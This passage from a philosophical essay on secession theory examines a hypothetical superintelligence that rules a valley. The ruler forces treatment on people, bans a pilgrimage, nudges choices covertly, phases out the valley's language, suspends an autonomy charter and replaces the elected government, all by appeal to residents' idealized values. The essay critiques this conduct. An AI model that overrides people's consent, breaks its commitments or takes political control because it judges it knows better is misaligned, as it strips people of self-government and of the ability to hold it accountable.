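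Ben-Moshe attaches conditions even to the treatment of Mr. R. Treatment is easiest to justify if he could recognize his earlier values as authoritative after thinking it through, and the doctors must not interfere with his ability to do so. They should keep explaining their decisions to people who can hold them accountable. If he still wants to die after long discussion, they should accept that this may be what he really values. A short delay therefore need not violate his right to security of the person, but years of treatment against a settled refusal would.

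If the superintelligence forced treatment on one person in a thousand each year, it would treat 2,000 of the valley's two million people against their will. Buchanan gives no number for "massive violations", and 2,000 may not seem massive. However, everyone else would know that the ruler would override their refusal too if it disagreed. That seems a good reason to count a standing policy of overriding informed and settled refusals as large in scale, whereas a few bad decisions that patients could appeal would not count.

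The pilgrimage ban is the first of the valley's four disputed acts. Suppose 100,000 people make the journey each year and one in a thousand dies. The ban would then save 100 lives a year, which is a serious reason for it. International human rights law allows limits on religious practice that are necessary for public safety. If the superintelligence closed the route to pilgrims and mountaineers alike because of the deaths, the ban would be hard to call persecution.

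The ban may not be necessary. A superintelligence could probably post rescuers along the route or repair the worst sections, and if that cut the deaths to five a year, the case for closing the route would be much weaker. Perhaps the pilgrims would reject these measures because the danger is part of the pilgrimage's purpose. In that case they have chosen the danger knowingly and are well enough informed by any reasonable standard, so the ban is hard paternalism and wrongs a great many people every year.

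The pilgrimage ban still probably falls short of a grievance by itself if people can otherwise practice their religion freely. It would be different if the pilgrimage were a religious duty that nothing else could satisfy. Over a million people might then be unable to practice their religion fully while the ban lasted, and a danger that rescuers could have handled would be a poor excuse.

The ruler's appeal to idealized values could also weaken its position. If the pilgrims' idealized selves would approve of the ban because they would care more about staying alive, the ban is still about safety. But if they would approve because, being better informed, they would have lost their faith, the ban is religious persecution, like closing a safe bridge to save worshippers from a foolish religion. That persecution would affect most of the valley.

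The valley's people are free to speak, and nothing suggests that the superintelligence controls what they read. If it did, that would be a clearer case than the pilgrimage. Keeping one suicide manual from people in despair may be soft paternalism, but a general filter that removed whatever the ruler thought would mislead or upset people would constantly restrict everyone's freedom of expression, which in international law includes the freedom to receive information. Soft paternalists could not defend such a filter, because their first remedy for ignorance is to inform people. The filter would also keep people from being adequately informed, which would give the ruler an excuse to override them again. It would be a grievance even on a strict remedial theory.

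A ruler who takes a child from its parents for the child's own good interferes with the parents to protect someone else, so this is not simply paternalism toward the parents. States also have more authority over children than over adults. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law requires minors to have blood transfusions even when their religious beliefs forbid it. Taking a child away from violent parents violates nobody's basic rights if the parents get a fair hearing.

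A superintelligence might apply a much more demanding test and ask whether the child would do better elsewhere. Nearly every parent could fail that test, just as nearly every choice is ill-informed compared with what a superintelligence knows. If a fifth of the valley's people are children, removing only 1% of those children from their homes would affect 4,000 of them. The remedy is again a fixed threshold for removal, such as serious abuse or neglect.

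Buchanan's list does not mention the family, so a strict reader objecting to the removal of children from their parents would have to rely on due process or the child's security of person. The due process complaint would be weak, because a superintelligence could hold fair hearings under a bad standard. It seems better to say that the list has a gap, since Buchanan bases human rights on the interests that make up a decent life, and for most people raising their own children is surely one of them. On that reasoning, removing thousands of children from adequate parents would be a grievance even if every child ended up happier.

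### Many small overrides

Suppose instead that the superintelligence overrides people's wishes only in mild ways, and is always correct. It plans meals, sets bedtimes, blocks bad investments, vetoes unsuitable partners and picks people's hobbies. If it took control of 3% of people's remaining decisions each year, they might hardly notice the change from year to year. But they would have only about 47% of their decisions left after 25 years, and about 5% after a century.

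A strict remedial theorist can argue that if no single override violates a basic right, the total number of violations is zero however many overrides there are. Modern states have thousands of safety rules, and few people think the thousandth gives a region the right to secede. Adding up overrides also requires a common unit, and it is not clear how many decisions about salt intake equal one decision about whom to marry.

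But one right on Buchanan's own list, the right against slavery, already protects people against the combined effect of many orders. A slave's day may consist largely of small orders to fetch water, sweep the yard or go to bed. Hardly any of these would be a grave injustice if it were the only one. Slavery is a grave injustice because somebody else can give all of them. Anyone who recognizes a right against slavery therefore can't consistently judge every order separately. The superintelligence's subjects could come to live much like a kind master's slaves, although they are not slaves, since it does not use them for its own ends.

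*Positive Alignment* argues that present AI systems can follow every explicit rule and still erode people's autonomy at scale. The paper gives this as a reason not to rely on avoiding listed harms, but it is also a reason not to judge a powerful ruler only by a list of forbidden acts.

Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life was best because it was "his own mode". If deciding for oneself is part of a good life, each override takes away a little of that good, so even a committed paternalist has a reason to track the total loss. A ruler that compares only the next small loss with the next small gain might approve ten thousand overrides in a row and leave people worse off than when it started.

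The problem of units is easier if one looks at which choices people still have. Joseph Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit with enough food to live on but no way out. He has plenty of decisions to make, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear, but almost no control over his life. People in a valley who could choose their socks but not their work, friends or beliefs would be in much the same position, however many choices about socks they had. By contrast, people in a state with ten thousand safety rules might still be able to choose all the things that matter most to them.

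Small overrides of people's wishes should together count as a grievance once they leave a large population with little of importance to decide and no prospect of regaining control. Decisions that people willingly hand over should not count toward this grievance. Someone who asks a superintelligence to manage her savings, for example, has not lost control of her life, provided she can take the job back. This view extends Buchanan's theory, since his list of basic rights includes no general right to run one's own life, but the right against slavery and his appeal to a decent life both support the extension. Someone who rejects it could still give small overrides some weight, following Stilz's view that a claim to self-determination is stronger if several complaints support it.

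A ruler might avoid even this test by influencing choices instead of blocking them. When a school cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf, both remain available, but more students take the fruit. This is a nudge, and most nudges are harmless. A superintelligence that knew each person's habits perfectly might arrange nearly every choice so that people picked what it wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it on learning about it, and if it would then stop working. By that standard, people in such a valley could have every option open and still have little control over their lives, and they might never find out.

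## Suppressing a culture for its members' good

The superintelligence's second disputed act in the valley case is phasing out schooling in the valley's language. This injures nobody physically, and the children may end up better educated. In an earlier version of his theory, in the 1991 book *Secession*, Buchanan allowed a group to leave a state to preserve its culture. Under that version, the valley might have been able to secede over the schooling without showing that anyone had treated it unjustly.

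### The ground that Buchanan dropped

John Tomasi sets out Buchanan's five conditions in a review of the book, *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*:

- The culture is genuinely in danger.
- Milder measures, such as special rights for the group within the state, would not save it.
- The culture meets minimum standards of justice, which a Nazi culture would not.
- The group does not want to found an illiberal state, one that denies basic civil and political rights and stops people from leaving.
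- Neither the state nor any third party has a valid claim to the territory.

Buchanan expected this argument to justify secession "only rarely", but he still used it against a purely remedial view. Weinstock (1993), in *Allen Buchanan, Secession*, reports his objection that basing secession only on past injustice overlooks other justifications, such as saving a threatened culture. By 2004 his own list of justifications contained only injustices, with no separate cultural ground.

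Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, gives four reasons why Buchanan attached little value to preserving cultures. Cultures change over time, and liberals should value states that contain several of them. If every culture could claim a state, states would keep dividing endlessly. Cultural secessions are also likely to lead to serious human rights violations. Freeman adds that Buchanan's wish for a practicable theory also drew him towards the remedial view.

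The fifth condition may have made the cultural ground redundant in any case. On Buchanan's later view, a state that provides justice has a valid claim to its territory, so no group inside a just state could meet the condition. A group inside an unjust state can object to the injustice without needing a cultural argument.

Gauthier (1994), in *Breaking Up*, notes the same condition and an exception Buchanan made to it. If the state has a valid claim but waives it, a group may secede to preserve its culture because both sides consent. But the appeal to culture then seems to add little. Gauthier prefers to base the right to secede on whether people want to share a state with one another, provided that those who leave don't gain by making others worse off. Culture is an unreliable guide to what people want, and he cites a 1992 survey in which only 53% of Northern Irish Catholics preferred a united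 Ireland, while 38% preferred to stay with the United Kingdom. On his approach, the valley's three votes would count for more than its language.

The valley loses little from the change in Buchanan's theory, since it would have struggled to meet the fifth condition, and it may even gain something. The 1991 argument requires a culture that can still be preserved, so a ruler could have defeated it by destroying the culture quickly enough. Under the new theory the valley has to show that phasing out its schools is an injustice, either to individuals or to the group, and that would remain true after the last speaker of its language had died.

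### Boarding schools and individual rights

Buchanan's list of basic rights does not mention language, but suppressing a language can violate several rights that are on it. In 1993 the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered a Quebec law that banned English from outdoor commercial signs. It concluded that a state may choose its official languages, but that it violates freedom of expression if it stops people from using the language of their choice outside public life. A ruler who closes a minority's clubs and private schools also restricts freedom of association, and doing so because of the members' ethnicity is persecution.

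Canada's residential schools violated nearly all of these rights, and their defenders said they were for the children's good. The government and several churches ran these boarding schools for Indigenous children from the 1880s to the 1990s. In 1883 Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament that a child who went to school on a reserve lived among "savages" and would become only a savage who could read and write. Officials and missionaries said that separating children from their parents would civilize the children and save their souls.

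In its 2015 final report, Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that at least 150,000 children had passed through the schools. It documented about 3,200 deaths, roughly 2% of the pupils, and believed the true number was higher. In nearly a third of these cases, nobody had recorded the child's name. Many schools punished children for speaking their own languages. The Commission called the policy "cultural genocide". It also concluded that the government had wanted to escape its obligations to Indigenous peoples and gain control of their land, so the motives were much less pure than the speeches suggested.

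A superintelligence could presumably run far better schools, where no child died, went hungry or was beaten. If it still took children from adequate parents, forbade them to speak their language and trained them out of their parents' religion, it would violate several basic rights of very many people. It would also choose its pupils by ethnicity. Even under a strict remedial theory, this would be a grievance without any deaths or beatings. It would still be one if the superintelligence were sincere, as Macdonald's government was not.

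Suppose instead that the children live at home, speak as they like outside class and keep their religion, but have all their lessons in the common language of the larger order. An appeal to individual rights is much weaker here. In a 1968 case about Belgium, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to education does not entitle parents to state schooling in the language they prefer. Many immigrant families live under this arrangement, and few people think it seriously wrongs them.

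### What a group can lose

An argument by the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka could explain why the arrangement might be worse for a settled minority. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he argues that a culture gives people the context in which they choose. A girl in the valley deciding whether to become a healer, marry young or leave for the coast has learned what each would mean from the language and stories around her. Liberals who care about her freedom to choose should therefore care about the culture that makes her choices intelligible, and may have to give special rights to minorities whose cultures would otherwise collapse.

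Buchanan relied on this argument in 1991, as Weinstock notes. It let him defend group rights while holding that only individuals matter in themselves. According to *Secession as a Remedial Right*, he thinks cultural groups have moral value and are entitled to protection because individuals treat them as social goods. So he has no objection in principle to saying that destroying a culture wrongs its members, but he doesn't include this wrong as a separate item on his list.

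A superintelligence could reply that it is replacing the context with a better one. The common language might have a thousand times as many books, and far more careers would be open to people who grew up speaking it. Jeremy Waldron's 1992 criticism of Kymlicka gives this reply some support. Waldron pointed out that many people live well with a mixture of cultures without belonging fully to any, so nobody seems to need one particular culture kept whole.

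Kymlicka answers that most people are too deeply tied to their own culture to exchange it without great loss. He later compared leaving it to taking a vow of poverty, which some people do willingly but nobody may demand of them. This argument works well for the valley's adults but less well for a child of five, who could grow up just as attached to the common language. The child's loss is mostly one of connection, for instance if she cannot follow her grandmother's jokes. Her parents lose the chance to pass on something they value, and for many people passing it on is a large part of having a culture.

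Renzo argues that suppressing a culture also harms its members politically. At the end of the nineteenth century, France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. These *assimilés* could vote, but Renzo denies that their votes expressed their own agency, because France had used coercion to shape the values that guided them. In his comparison, a man who opens a safe because someone threatens his children still decides based on what he cares about, but if a hypnotist makes him open it, the decision isn't his. Forced assimilation is more like hypnosis than a threat, because it changes what people care about to suit the ruler.

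The French methods included mental and physical abuse, which the superintelligence would avoid. But hypnosis doesn't hurt either, so the superintelligence can't answer Renzo just by being gentle. Suppose it closes the valley's schools, educates a generation in its own, and then holds a fourth vote in which 71% choose to stay. That result would be weak evidence that the valley accepted the superintelligence's rule, because it had spent 20 years shaping the voters' views.

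All schooling forms voters, which is a problem for this argument. French teachers taught Breton children to be French, and parents in the valley presumably hope that their own schools will teach children to love the valley. Renzo must therefore be objecting to outsiders imposing the values, and to their using means that the community cannot refuse. The superintelligence does both if it runs the schools against the valley's wishes, but would do neither if the valley had hired it to teach.

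International law recognizes this kind of wrong. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture, and a right to establish and control schools that teach in their own languages. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Canada voted against it but later changed its position. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and by its own terms it does not authorize anyone to break up a sovereign state. It protects the valley's people only if they are Indigenous.

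The 1948 Genocide Convention leaves out cultural genocide. Early drafts included it, covering acts such as bans on a group's language, but delegates voted to remove it. Some argued that such matters belonged with human rights and the protection of minorities. The Convention does count forcibly transferring a group's children to another group as genocide, if the aim is to destroy the group. A remedial theorist who adopted this legal definition would therefore not count even the complete loss of a language as genocide.

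But the drafters were defining a crime for which courts could punish individuals, whereas a theory of secession is meant to determine whether a state still has a claim to a territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Buchanan's first ground for secession as genocide "or other large-scale violations of basic human rights". If Kymlicka is right about how much people lose with their culture, a ruler who deliberately destroys one seems to fail its subjects on about the same scale, even if they keep every right Buchanan names.

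### Three ways to lose a language

The simplest way for the valley's language to disappear is for the superintelligence to ban it. Parents may not teach it, shops may not display it, and no one may sing the old songs. This violates the freedom of expression of two million people and is a grievance on every version of the remedial theory. A rule that pilots and surgeons must use the common language at work would be different, because it would serve a narrow safety purpose and leave people free to speak as they like everywhere else.

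The case as first described, in which the schools are being phased out, is harder. If the superintelligence only stops paying for them, the parents can set up their own, which might be a real option in a human economy. But if the superintelligence allocates most of the valley's resources, parents may have no way to pay teachers, and withdrawing support would amount to a ban.

Calling the withdrawal neutral would also be misleading. A state can do without an official religion, but it has to run its schools in some language. Funding schools in only one language favors the people who already speak it. A fairer policy would let the valley spend its share of the school budget on schools in its own language. If the superintelligence offered this and parents still sent their children elsewhere, the valley would have little to complain about.

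If the superintelligence refuses, its reasons matter. It might be short of teachers, though that seems unlikely. Or it might want the language to die out because it thinks people would be better off without it. In that case, it would be using its control of the schools to end a culture whose members want to keep it. Seymour would count this as a grievance, because the right to internal self-determination he defends covers a nation's cultural development. On Buchanan's three grounds, the valley would have to rely on its charter or argue that the policy is a slow form of ethnic persecution. The second argument has some force, because whether a policy counts as persecution can depend on its purpose.

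In the third version, the superintelligence leaves the schools alone and offers things that people come to prefer. Its tutors are excellent and teach in the common language, and its films are funnier. Young people in the valley start to joke and flirt in the common language, and within 60 years only old people still speak the valley's own.

Tomasi asked how anyone applying Buchanan's 1991 conditions could tell a culture in real danger from one that was changing naturally. Kymlicka's distinction between a culture's existence and its character at a given time answers part of the question. In the 1960s, Quebec turned away from the Catholic Church within about a decade, and much of what people had considered French-Canadian life disappeared. But the people of Quebec chose these changes themselves, and they still had a French-speaking society in which to make further choices. A ruler who had frozen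 Quebec in 1950 to protect its culture would also have been suppressing its people's choices.

The distinction between ending a culture and changing its character helps less with a language, since losing the language may do both. The judgment then depends on how people came to give it up. If they could have kept it without undue hardship and knew what was happening, the change seems ordinary, even if sad. Languages have died in this way under governments that meant no harm. The superintelligence could surely foresee that its films would finish off the language, but that does not mean it arranged the loss.

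Suppose the superintelligence did design the films and tutors so that the valley would drop its language without noticing. One test would be to publish the plan. If people read it and carried on as before, they would be knowingly choosing the common language. If they were outraged and went back to the old schools, the plan had worked only because they did not know about it, and it would be closer to suppression than to cultural change. It would still be milder than a ban, since anyone who recognized the plan could ignore it.

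Even without a hidden plan, individual choices can produce a result that nobody wanted. Each parent may prefer lessons in the common language for her own child while hoping that the valley's language survives. If every parent chooses this way, the language dies. A self-governing community can pass a law to address this problem. Since 1977, Quebec has required most children in its publicly funded schools to study in French, and many French speakers support the policy although it limits their own choices. The valley cannot pass such a law while the superintelligence controls its schools. If the language then dies, the superintelligence cannot fairly say that people freely chose this outcome, because it took away their means of protecting the language.

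Weinstock raises a related objection to Buchanan's treatment of Quebec. Buchanan proposed gathering hard data to find out whether Quebec's culture was in danger, but all his questions were about language and the arts. He did not consider that how a people governs itself may be one of the main expressions of its culture. If so, the valley could have lost an important part of its culture when its elected government fell, even if every child still spoke the language.

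Past suppression can also make a later choice less free. According to census figures cited by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the share of Indigenous people in Canada whose first language was an Indigenous one fell from 26% in 1996 to 18% in 2006 and 14.5% in 2011. The last residential school had closed in the 1990s, so by 2006 no school was punishing children for speaking these languages, but parents who had lost a language at school could not pass it on. If the superintelligence banned the valley's language for 30 years and then lifted the ban, it could not treat the decline that followed as ordinary cultural change.

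### When the culture does the harm

A defender of the superintelligence may object that some cultural practices harm the people who grow up with them. Suppose families in the valley marry off their daughters at 14. The superintelligence forbids these marriages, and the elders complain that it is destroying the heart of their culture. On a remedial theory, the elders have no grievance, because a ruler who stops forced marriage is protecting a basic right.

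Buchanan's 1991 conditions led to the same result, because they excluded unjust cultures and groups that wanted an illiberal state. Stilz's theory is more generous to minorities, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also thinks that a group whose aims conflict with basic justice has no claim to self-determination. The slaveholders of the American South could not justify secession by pointing out that the Union would never honor their values.

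This permits a ruler to suppress the practice, but not everything that surrounds it. Songs in the valley's language may praise child brides, and the superintelligence might think the custom would disappear sooner if the language did. But it could prosecute forced marriages without suppressing the language. Destroying a culture to end one of its customs would also harm the girls, who presumably want to escape the marriages without losing their language.

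The case is harder when both sides are in the wrong. Suppose the superintelligence has banned the valley's language, and the valley's leaders intend to bring back child marriage after independence. The ban gives the valley a grievance, but it does not entitle the valley to violate girls' rights. Kymlicka often supports protecting a minority from outside pressure, but he generally opposes letting the minority restrict its own members' freedom. An arrangement in line with this distinction might restore the valley's schools and language while an outside court kept the power to annul forced marriages. If the valley insisted on full independence, others could fairly require guarantees for the girls first.

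Weinstock shares Buchanan's preference for liberal arrangements but thinks Buchanan underestimates their drawbacks. Liberal values take priority whenever they conflict with a community's particular ways, so all communities are judged by one standard, even under a theory meant to make room for them. This is tolerable if the standard is a short list of basic rights, but the drawback is much greater if a superintelligence could suppress any custom that was worse for people than the best alternative.

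The superintelligence's most plausible objection to the valley's schools is that children who speak only a small language have fewer opportunities. That is a real disadvantage, and Kymlicka's concern for choice gives some reason to correct it. But children can learn two languages, and a superintelligence could easily teach them both, so it does not need to close the schools to achieve the benefit it claims to want.

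### Whose idealized values?

The superintelligence may still say that the valley's people would approve if they were wiser. This claim is especially doubtful for a culture, because people idealized in this way can lose the attachments that make it up. Someone who knew every way of life from the inside, as some full-information accounts require, might feel no special tie to any of them.

People who knew every other culture as well as their own might lose their special attachment to it, but that wouldn't show the attachment was a mistake. A mother who knew a million other children as well as her own might find it hard to love hers best, but we wouldn't conclude that she loves hers now only because she is badly informed. Some attachments do rest on errors. If people in the valley love their language because they believe it was the first ever spoken, learning some history may weaken their attachment.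 But most people love their language because they grew up with it, and no fact about other languages counts against that reason.

Coherent extrapolated volition makes the problem worse, because the idealized people of the valley would have done much of their growing up among eight billion outsiders. If they no longer cared about the valley's language, the superintelligence would have assimilated them in a model and then used their approval to justify assimilating the real people. Renzo's doubt about the votes of the *assimilés* would also apply to this approval.

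If the superintelligence extrapolated only the valley's people, they might instead become more attached to their language, so the two methods could lead to opposite conclusions about the schools.

Even someone who had outgrown the valley's language might want the people who pray and joke in it to keep their schools, because wise people would be unlikely to want to take away something harmless that others love.

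The superintelligence would also have to decide who counts as a member. A culture has no mind to idealize, so it would have to start from particular people, and the valley contains elders, teenagers who find the old songs embarrassing, and the 29% who didn't vote to leave. Some parents would gladly choose schools in the common language. Offering both kinds of school would let each family decide, without anyone having to work out what the culture as a whole would want under ideal conditions.

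## Breaking a promise of autonomy, or taking power without consent

The third disputed act is that the superintelligence suspended the charter, which gave the valley control of its schools and of health and family law. The dispute over the schools would hardly have arisen if it had kept the charter. The fourth disputed act is that it replaced the valley's elected government without a vote. Both acts resemble grounds on Buchanan's list, and good results do not easily excuse either. Similarly, a landlord has no right to move a tenant's belongings into another flat while the tenant is on holiday, even if the new flat is better.

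### Why a broken agreement counts

*Secession as a Remedial Right* compares an autonomy agreement to a special clause in a contract. Buchanan denies that nations have a general right to govern themselves, so on his view the valley's right comes from its charter. The comparison explains why breaking the charter is wrong. It doesn't explain why the wrong is grave, because a state that breaks a contract to buy buses owes the manufacturer money, not territory.

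A 1995 essay by Buchanan, written before he added broken agreements to his list, suggests a better explanation. He wanted a presumption against secession and in favor of self-government within the state, which could include power over land, natural resources and taxes. He was asking dissatisfied groups to accept less than independence, which is fair only if they can keep the powers they get. He also argued that every right of self-government limits the state's sovereignty, because the state is no longer the only legitimate lawmaker. A state that cancels the agreement takes back authority it had given up, so the breach is a little like an annexation.

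The valley's complaint is stronger if it joined the larger order because of the charter, since the superintelligence is then holding the valley to an agreement while refusing to keep its own side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that regions unsure how a new union will work may join only if the constitution lets them leave. A promise of autonomy, like the charter's, can persuade them in the same way.

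Buchanan requires the violation to be persistent, which could mean that the state breaks the agreement repeatedly or that it breaks it once and never corrects the breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the ground as covering major violations and "unilateral revocation", which may be a single decree. A ministry that pays the valley's teachers a week late every month breaks the charter persistently, but that should not be grounds for secession. The most sensible reading is that the breach must affect something important and that the state must have failed to correct it when it had the chance.

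A long suspension is not necessarily persistent in this sense. Britain suspended Northern Ireland's assembly in October 2002, after cooperation between the governing parties collapsed, and restored it in May 2007. Ministers tried throughout that period to get the parties back into government. The superintelligence also calls its act a suspension, so it should be able to say what would end the suspension. If it will restore the charter only when the valley's people want what their idealized selves would want, it has revoked the charter.

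### Kosovo and Eritrea

Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, one of Yugoslavia's six republics. Under the Yugoslav constitution of 1974, it had its own assembly, courts and police, and Serbia could not change the province's status without the assembly's agreement. Slobodan Milošević, who led Serbia's Communist party, set out to end this arrangement. On 23 March 1989, with tanks and police outside, the assembly approved amendments that gave Serbia control of the province's police and courts. Serbia's parliament adopted them five days later, and more than 20 people died in unrest. In July 1990, Serbia dissolved the assembly.

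Over the next few years, Serbian authorities dismissed more than 100,000 Albanians from public jobs, and Albanian teachers held classes in private houses. In an unofficial referendum in 1991, nearly all Albanian voters chose independence, but only Albania recognized the result. War broke out in 1998. Serbian and Yugoslav forces killed thousands of civilians, and during NATO's bombing campaign in 1999 they drove out more than 800,000 people. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice found that the declaration did not violate international law.

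Eritrea had been an Italian colony, and Britain administered it after 1941. In 1950 the United Nations General Assembly decided that it should become a self-governing unit in a federation with Ethiopia. The federation began in September 1952, and Eritrea had its own constitution, elected assembly, flag and official languages. Ethiopia soon began to dismantle Eritrea's self-government. In 1955 Emperor Haile Selassie's representative told the assembly that he saw no difference between Eritrea's internal affairs and Ethiopia's. Over the following years, Ethiopia banned political parties, replaced Tigrinya and Arabic with Amharic as the official language, and took down the flag. In November 1962 the emperor dissolved the federation and made Eritrea a province. Officials said the Eritrean assembly had agreed, though accounts differ on whether its members voted. A war of independence had begun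 in 1961 and lasted until 1991.

Both cases were so violent that it is hard to tell how much the broken agreement mattered by itself. Kosovo between 1990 and 1997 is a partial test, because Serbia had ended its autonomy but had not begun the mass killings. However, Serbia also dismissed people from their jobs for being Albanian, which is ethnic persecution and violates a basic right on Buchanan's list. Eritrea up to 1962 is a better test. Ethiopia jailed opponents, and its allies' police shot strikers in 1958, but Eritreans' main loss in that decade was self-government. If Haile Selassie had ruled them gently and competently after 1962, the broken federation would have been their main complaint.

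The breach made autonomy a less believable offer, which the violence alone would not have done. Eritrean exiles founded their first armed movement in 1960, after watching Ethiopia dismantle self-government for eight years but before Ethiopian troops carried out the worst massacres of the war. In 2007 the United Nations envoy for Kosovo, Martti Ahtisaari, concluded that autonomy within Serbia was no longer tenable. The war explains much of his conclusion, but Kosovo's Albanians also had reason to doubt a new promise of autonomy because Serbia had broken the previous one.

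Other governments responded more to violence than to broken promises of autonomy. Only one state recognized Kosovo in 1991, after it lost its autonomy, but more than 100 have done so since 2008, following the violence of the late 1990s. The General Assembly did not take up Ethiopia's ending of its federation with Eritrea, even though the Assembly had designed that federation. This inaction is weak evidence that the breaches were minor, because many governments have restless regions of their own and would rather treat broken autonomy agreements as an internal matter.

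The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that the greater the risk of large-scale violence, the more severe the injustice needed to justify secession. In Yugoslavia the risk was very high, so Kosovo's loss of autonomy alone might not have justified secession in 1991. If a superintelligence would let the valley go peacefully, a similar breach might be enough.

### Would the valley release its ruler?

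Both Milošević and Haile Selassie wanted the regional assembly to appear to agree. They evidently saw some value in having the people to whom the promise was made release them from it, even under coercion. A superintelligence might claim to be released without coercing anyone, on the grounds that the valley's people would give up the charter if they knew more.

Ordinary promises give this defense some support. A man has promised to bring red wine to a friend's dinner, but the shop has only white and his phone is dead. He buys the white because he is sure she would tell him to, and he does nothing wrong. He has to guess because he cannot ask her. If she were in the shop with him and said she wanted red, it would be strange for him to buy white because a better-informed version of her would prefer it.

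The valley's people are in the position of the friend in the shop. If the superintelligence knows something that should change their minds about the charter, it can tell them and ask them to vote. If they hear the reasons and still want to keep the charter, they have refused to release the superintelligence from its promise.

Philosophers often think of a promise as giving someone else control over what the promisor may do. In a 1955 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. The mother benefits, but the friend holds the right, and only he can release the man from the promise. Suppose the man decides that she would be better off in a nursing home. He can call his friend and argue for the move, but even if he is right, he remains bound by the promise unless his friend releases him.

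On this view, idealized release does not free anyone from a promise, because people exercise a power only by doing something. An aunt who would leave her house to her nephew if she knew how kind he was has not left him the house. The earlier doubts about hypothetical consent apply here too, and a promise strengthens them. Without the charter, the superintelligence could argue that the valley's schools were its business, but the larger order accepted that they were the valley's business when it promised to leave them alone.

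A defender could answer that the power of release exists to serve the valley's people, so the ruler should follow the decision that would serve them best. But people can also want to make the decision themselves, for its own sake. Renzo imagines that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do what Renzo prefers. He argues that he would still be wronged, because he wanted to settle the matter with his wife. Similarly, even if the valley's people would have given up the charter after long discussion, the superintelligence has taken that discussion away from them.

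The superintelligence also replaced the valley's elected government, the body that could most easily have released it from its promise. That government might have agreed to amend the charter. Only the people themselves are left to release it, and their three votes don't look like a release because they were about independence, not the charter. Some of the 29% who did not vote to leave may have wanted to stay under the charter, so a vote on restoring it might win more than 71%.

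### Changed circumstances

A ruler might instead admit that nobody has released it and say that the world has changed since it made the promise. International law accepts this excuse for treaties, but only within narrow limits. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may rely on a change of circumstances only if:

- the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it
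- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent
- the change radically transforms what the state still has to do

The rule does not apply to treaties that fix a boundary. A state also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty.

Hungary tested these limits in a dispute over dams on the Danube. It had signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build them, but stopped work in 1989 and later announced that it was ending the treaty. It cited the fall of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument. It found that the changes had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations and that the new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

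The valley's charter is probably not a treaty, but these limits are a reasonable standard for a serious promise. The most obvious change is that the valley now has a ruler who could run its schools and hospitals better than it can. If the superintelligence made the promise itself, it may have had much the same abilities at the time. If a human government made it, perhaps nobody foresaw such a ruler. But even then the promise has not become harder to keep, because the charter requires the ruler to leave certain matters to the valley, and a superintelligence can do that as easily as anyone.

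A superintelligence that claims the valley as the successor to the previous rulers should also accept their obligations, including the promise of autonomy. New governments normally inherit the treaties of the old ones, even after a revolution.

Some changes would be serious enough to justify renegotiating part of the charter. Suppose that when the charter was written, control of health meant running clinics and training midwives, but a new disease now spreads from the valley to other regions within days. The valley's control of health now includes control over a danger to everyone else, which neither side had in mind. This would justify renegotiating the health clause, and perhaps acting before the talks were finished, but it would not affect the clauses on schools and family law.

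### When keeping the promise would do harm

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend. The friend later goes mad and asks for them back, and Socrates thinks it would be wrong to return them. If he is right, breaking a promise can be justified when keeping it would harm the person it was made to.

The example supports the superintelligence's case less than it seems to. The man may keep the weapons because his friend is temporarily unable to make decisions, and he should return them when the friend recovers. Being able to look after them better would not entitle him to keep them. The valley's people are competent adults, even if the superintelligence makes better decisions than they do.

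Suppose the valley's hospitals lose 300 patients a year whom the superintelligence could have saved. Those deaths matter despite the charter. But the superintelligence could open hospitals just outside the valley, treat anyone who came, and offer the valley's doctors free advice. The charter gives the valley control of its own hospitals, but that doesn't justify stopping patients from traveling. If these measures saved 280 of the 300, the superintelligence would have to justify breaking the charter by the remaining 20 deaths, and some of those patients might have refused its help anyway.

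The harm defense is much stronger when the people harmed had no say in the promise. The charter covers family law, so a valley court might keep returning children to violent parents. The superintelligence may overrule that court, because its promise to adults cannot cancel its duties to children. As with forced marriage, though, protecting the children does not require it to take over everything else.

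### A promise the ruler can end

Suppose a bank promises not to call in a loan for ten years unless it comes to believe that doing so would be better for the borrower. Even if the bank is sincere, the borrower cannot safely build a house with the money, because her security depends on what the bank later believes is good for her.

A charter that binds the superintelligence only while it agrees with the charter has the same defect. Running a school system in a small language takes long preparation. Someone has to write textbooks and train teachers, and young people have to decide whether teaching in that language is a sensible career. If there were a 5% chance each year that the superintelligence would change its mind, the charter would have only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. A careful parent might then advise her daughter to study something else, and the charter could fail even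 if the superintelligence never broke it.

The valley's people need a promise even from a benevolent ruler, because they cannot predict its actions from its benevolence alone. They cannot work out what their idealized selves would want, and if they could, they would need the superintelligence's guidance much less. They can, however, read the charter and see whether the ruler is following it.

The superintelligence has a reason to keep promises even by its own standard. Well-informed people living under a ruler far stronger than themselves would probably want it to be able to bind itself, since they have few other protections. They might prefer a ruler that keeps its word to one that breaks it whenever doing so would bring a modest improvement. When the superintelligence offered other regions a charter, they would also consider what had happened to the valley's charter.

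The assurance does not have to be absolute. The valley's people could still plan around a charter that allowed the superintelligence to take over the hospitals for 90 days in an epidemic. But if the superintelligence has suspended the whole charter and the valley has no way to get it back, the third act meets Buchanan's condition on either sensible reading of "persistent", and it would be a grievance even if every school and hospital improved.

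### Displacing a legitimate government

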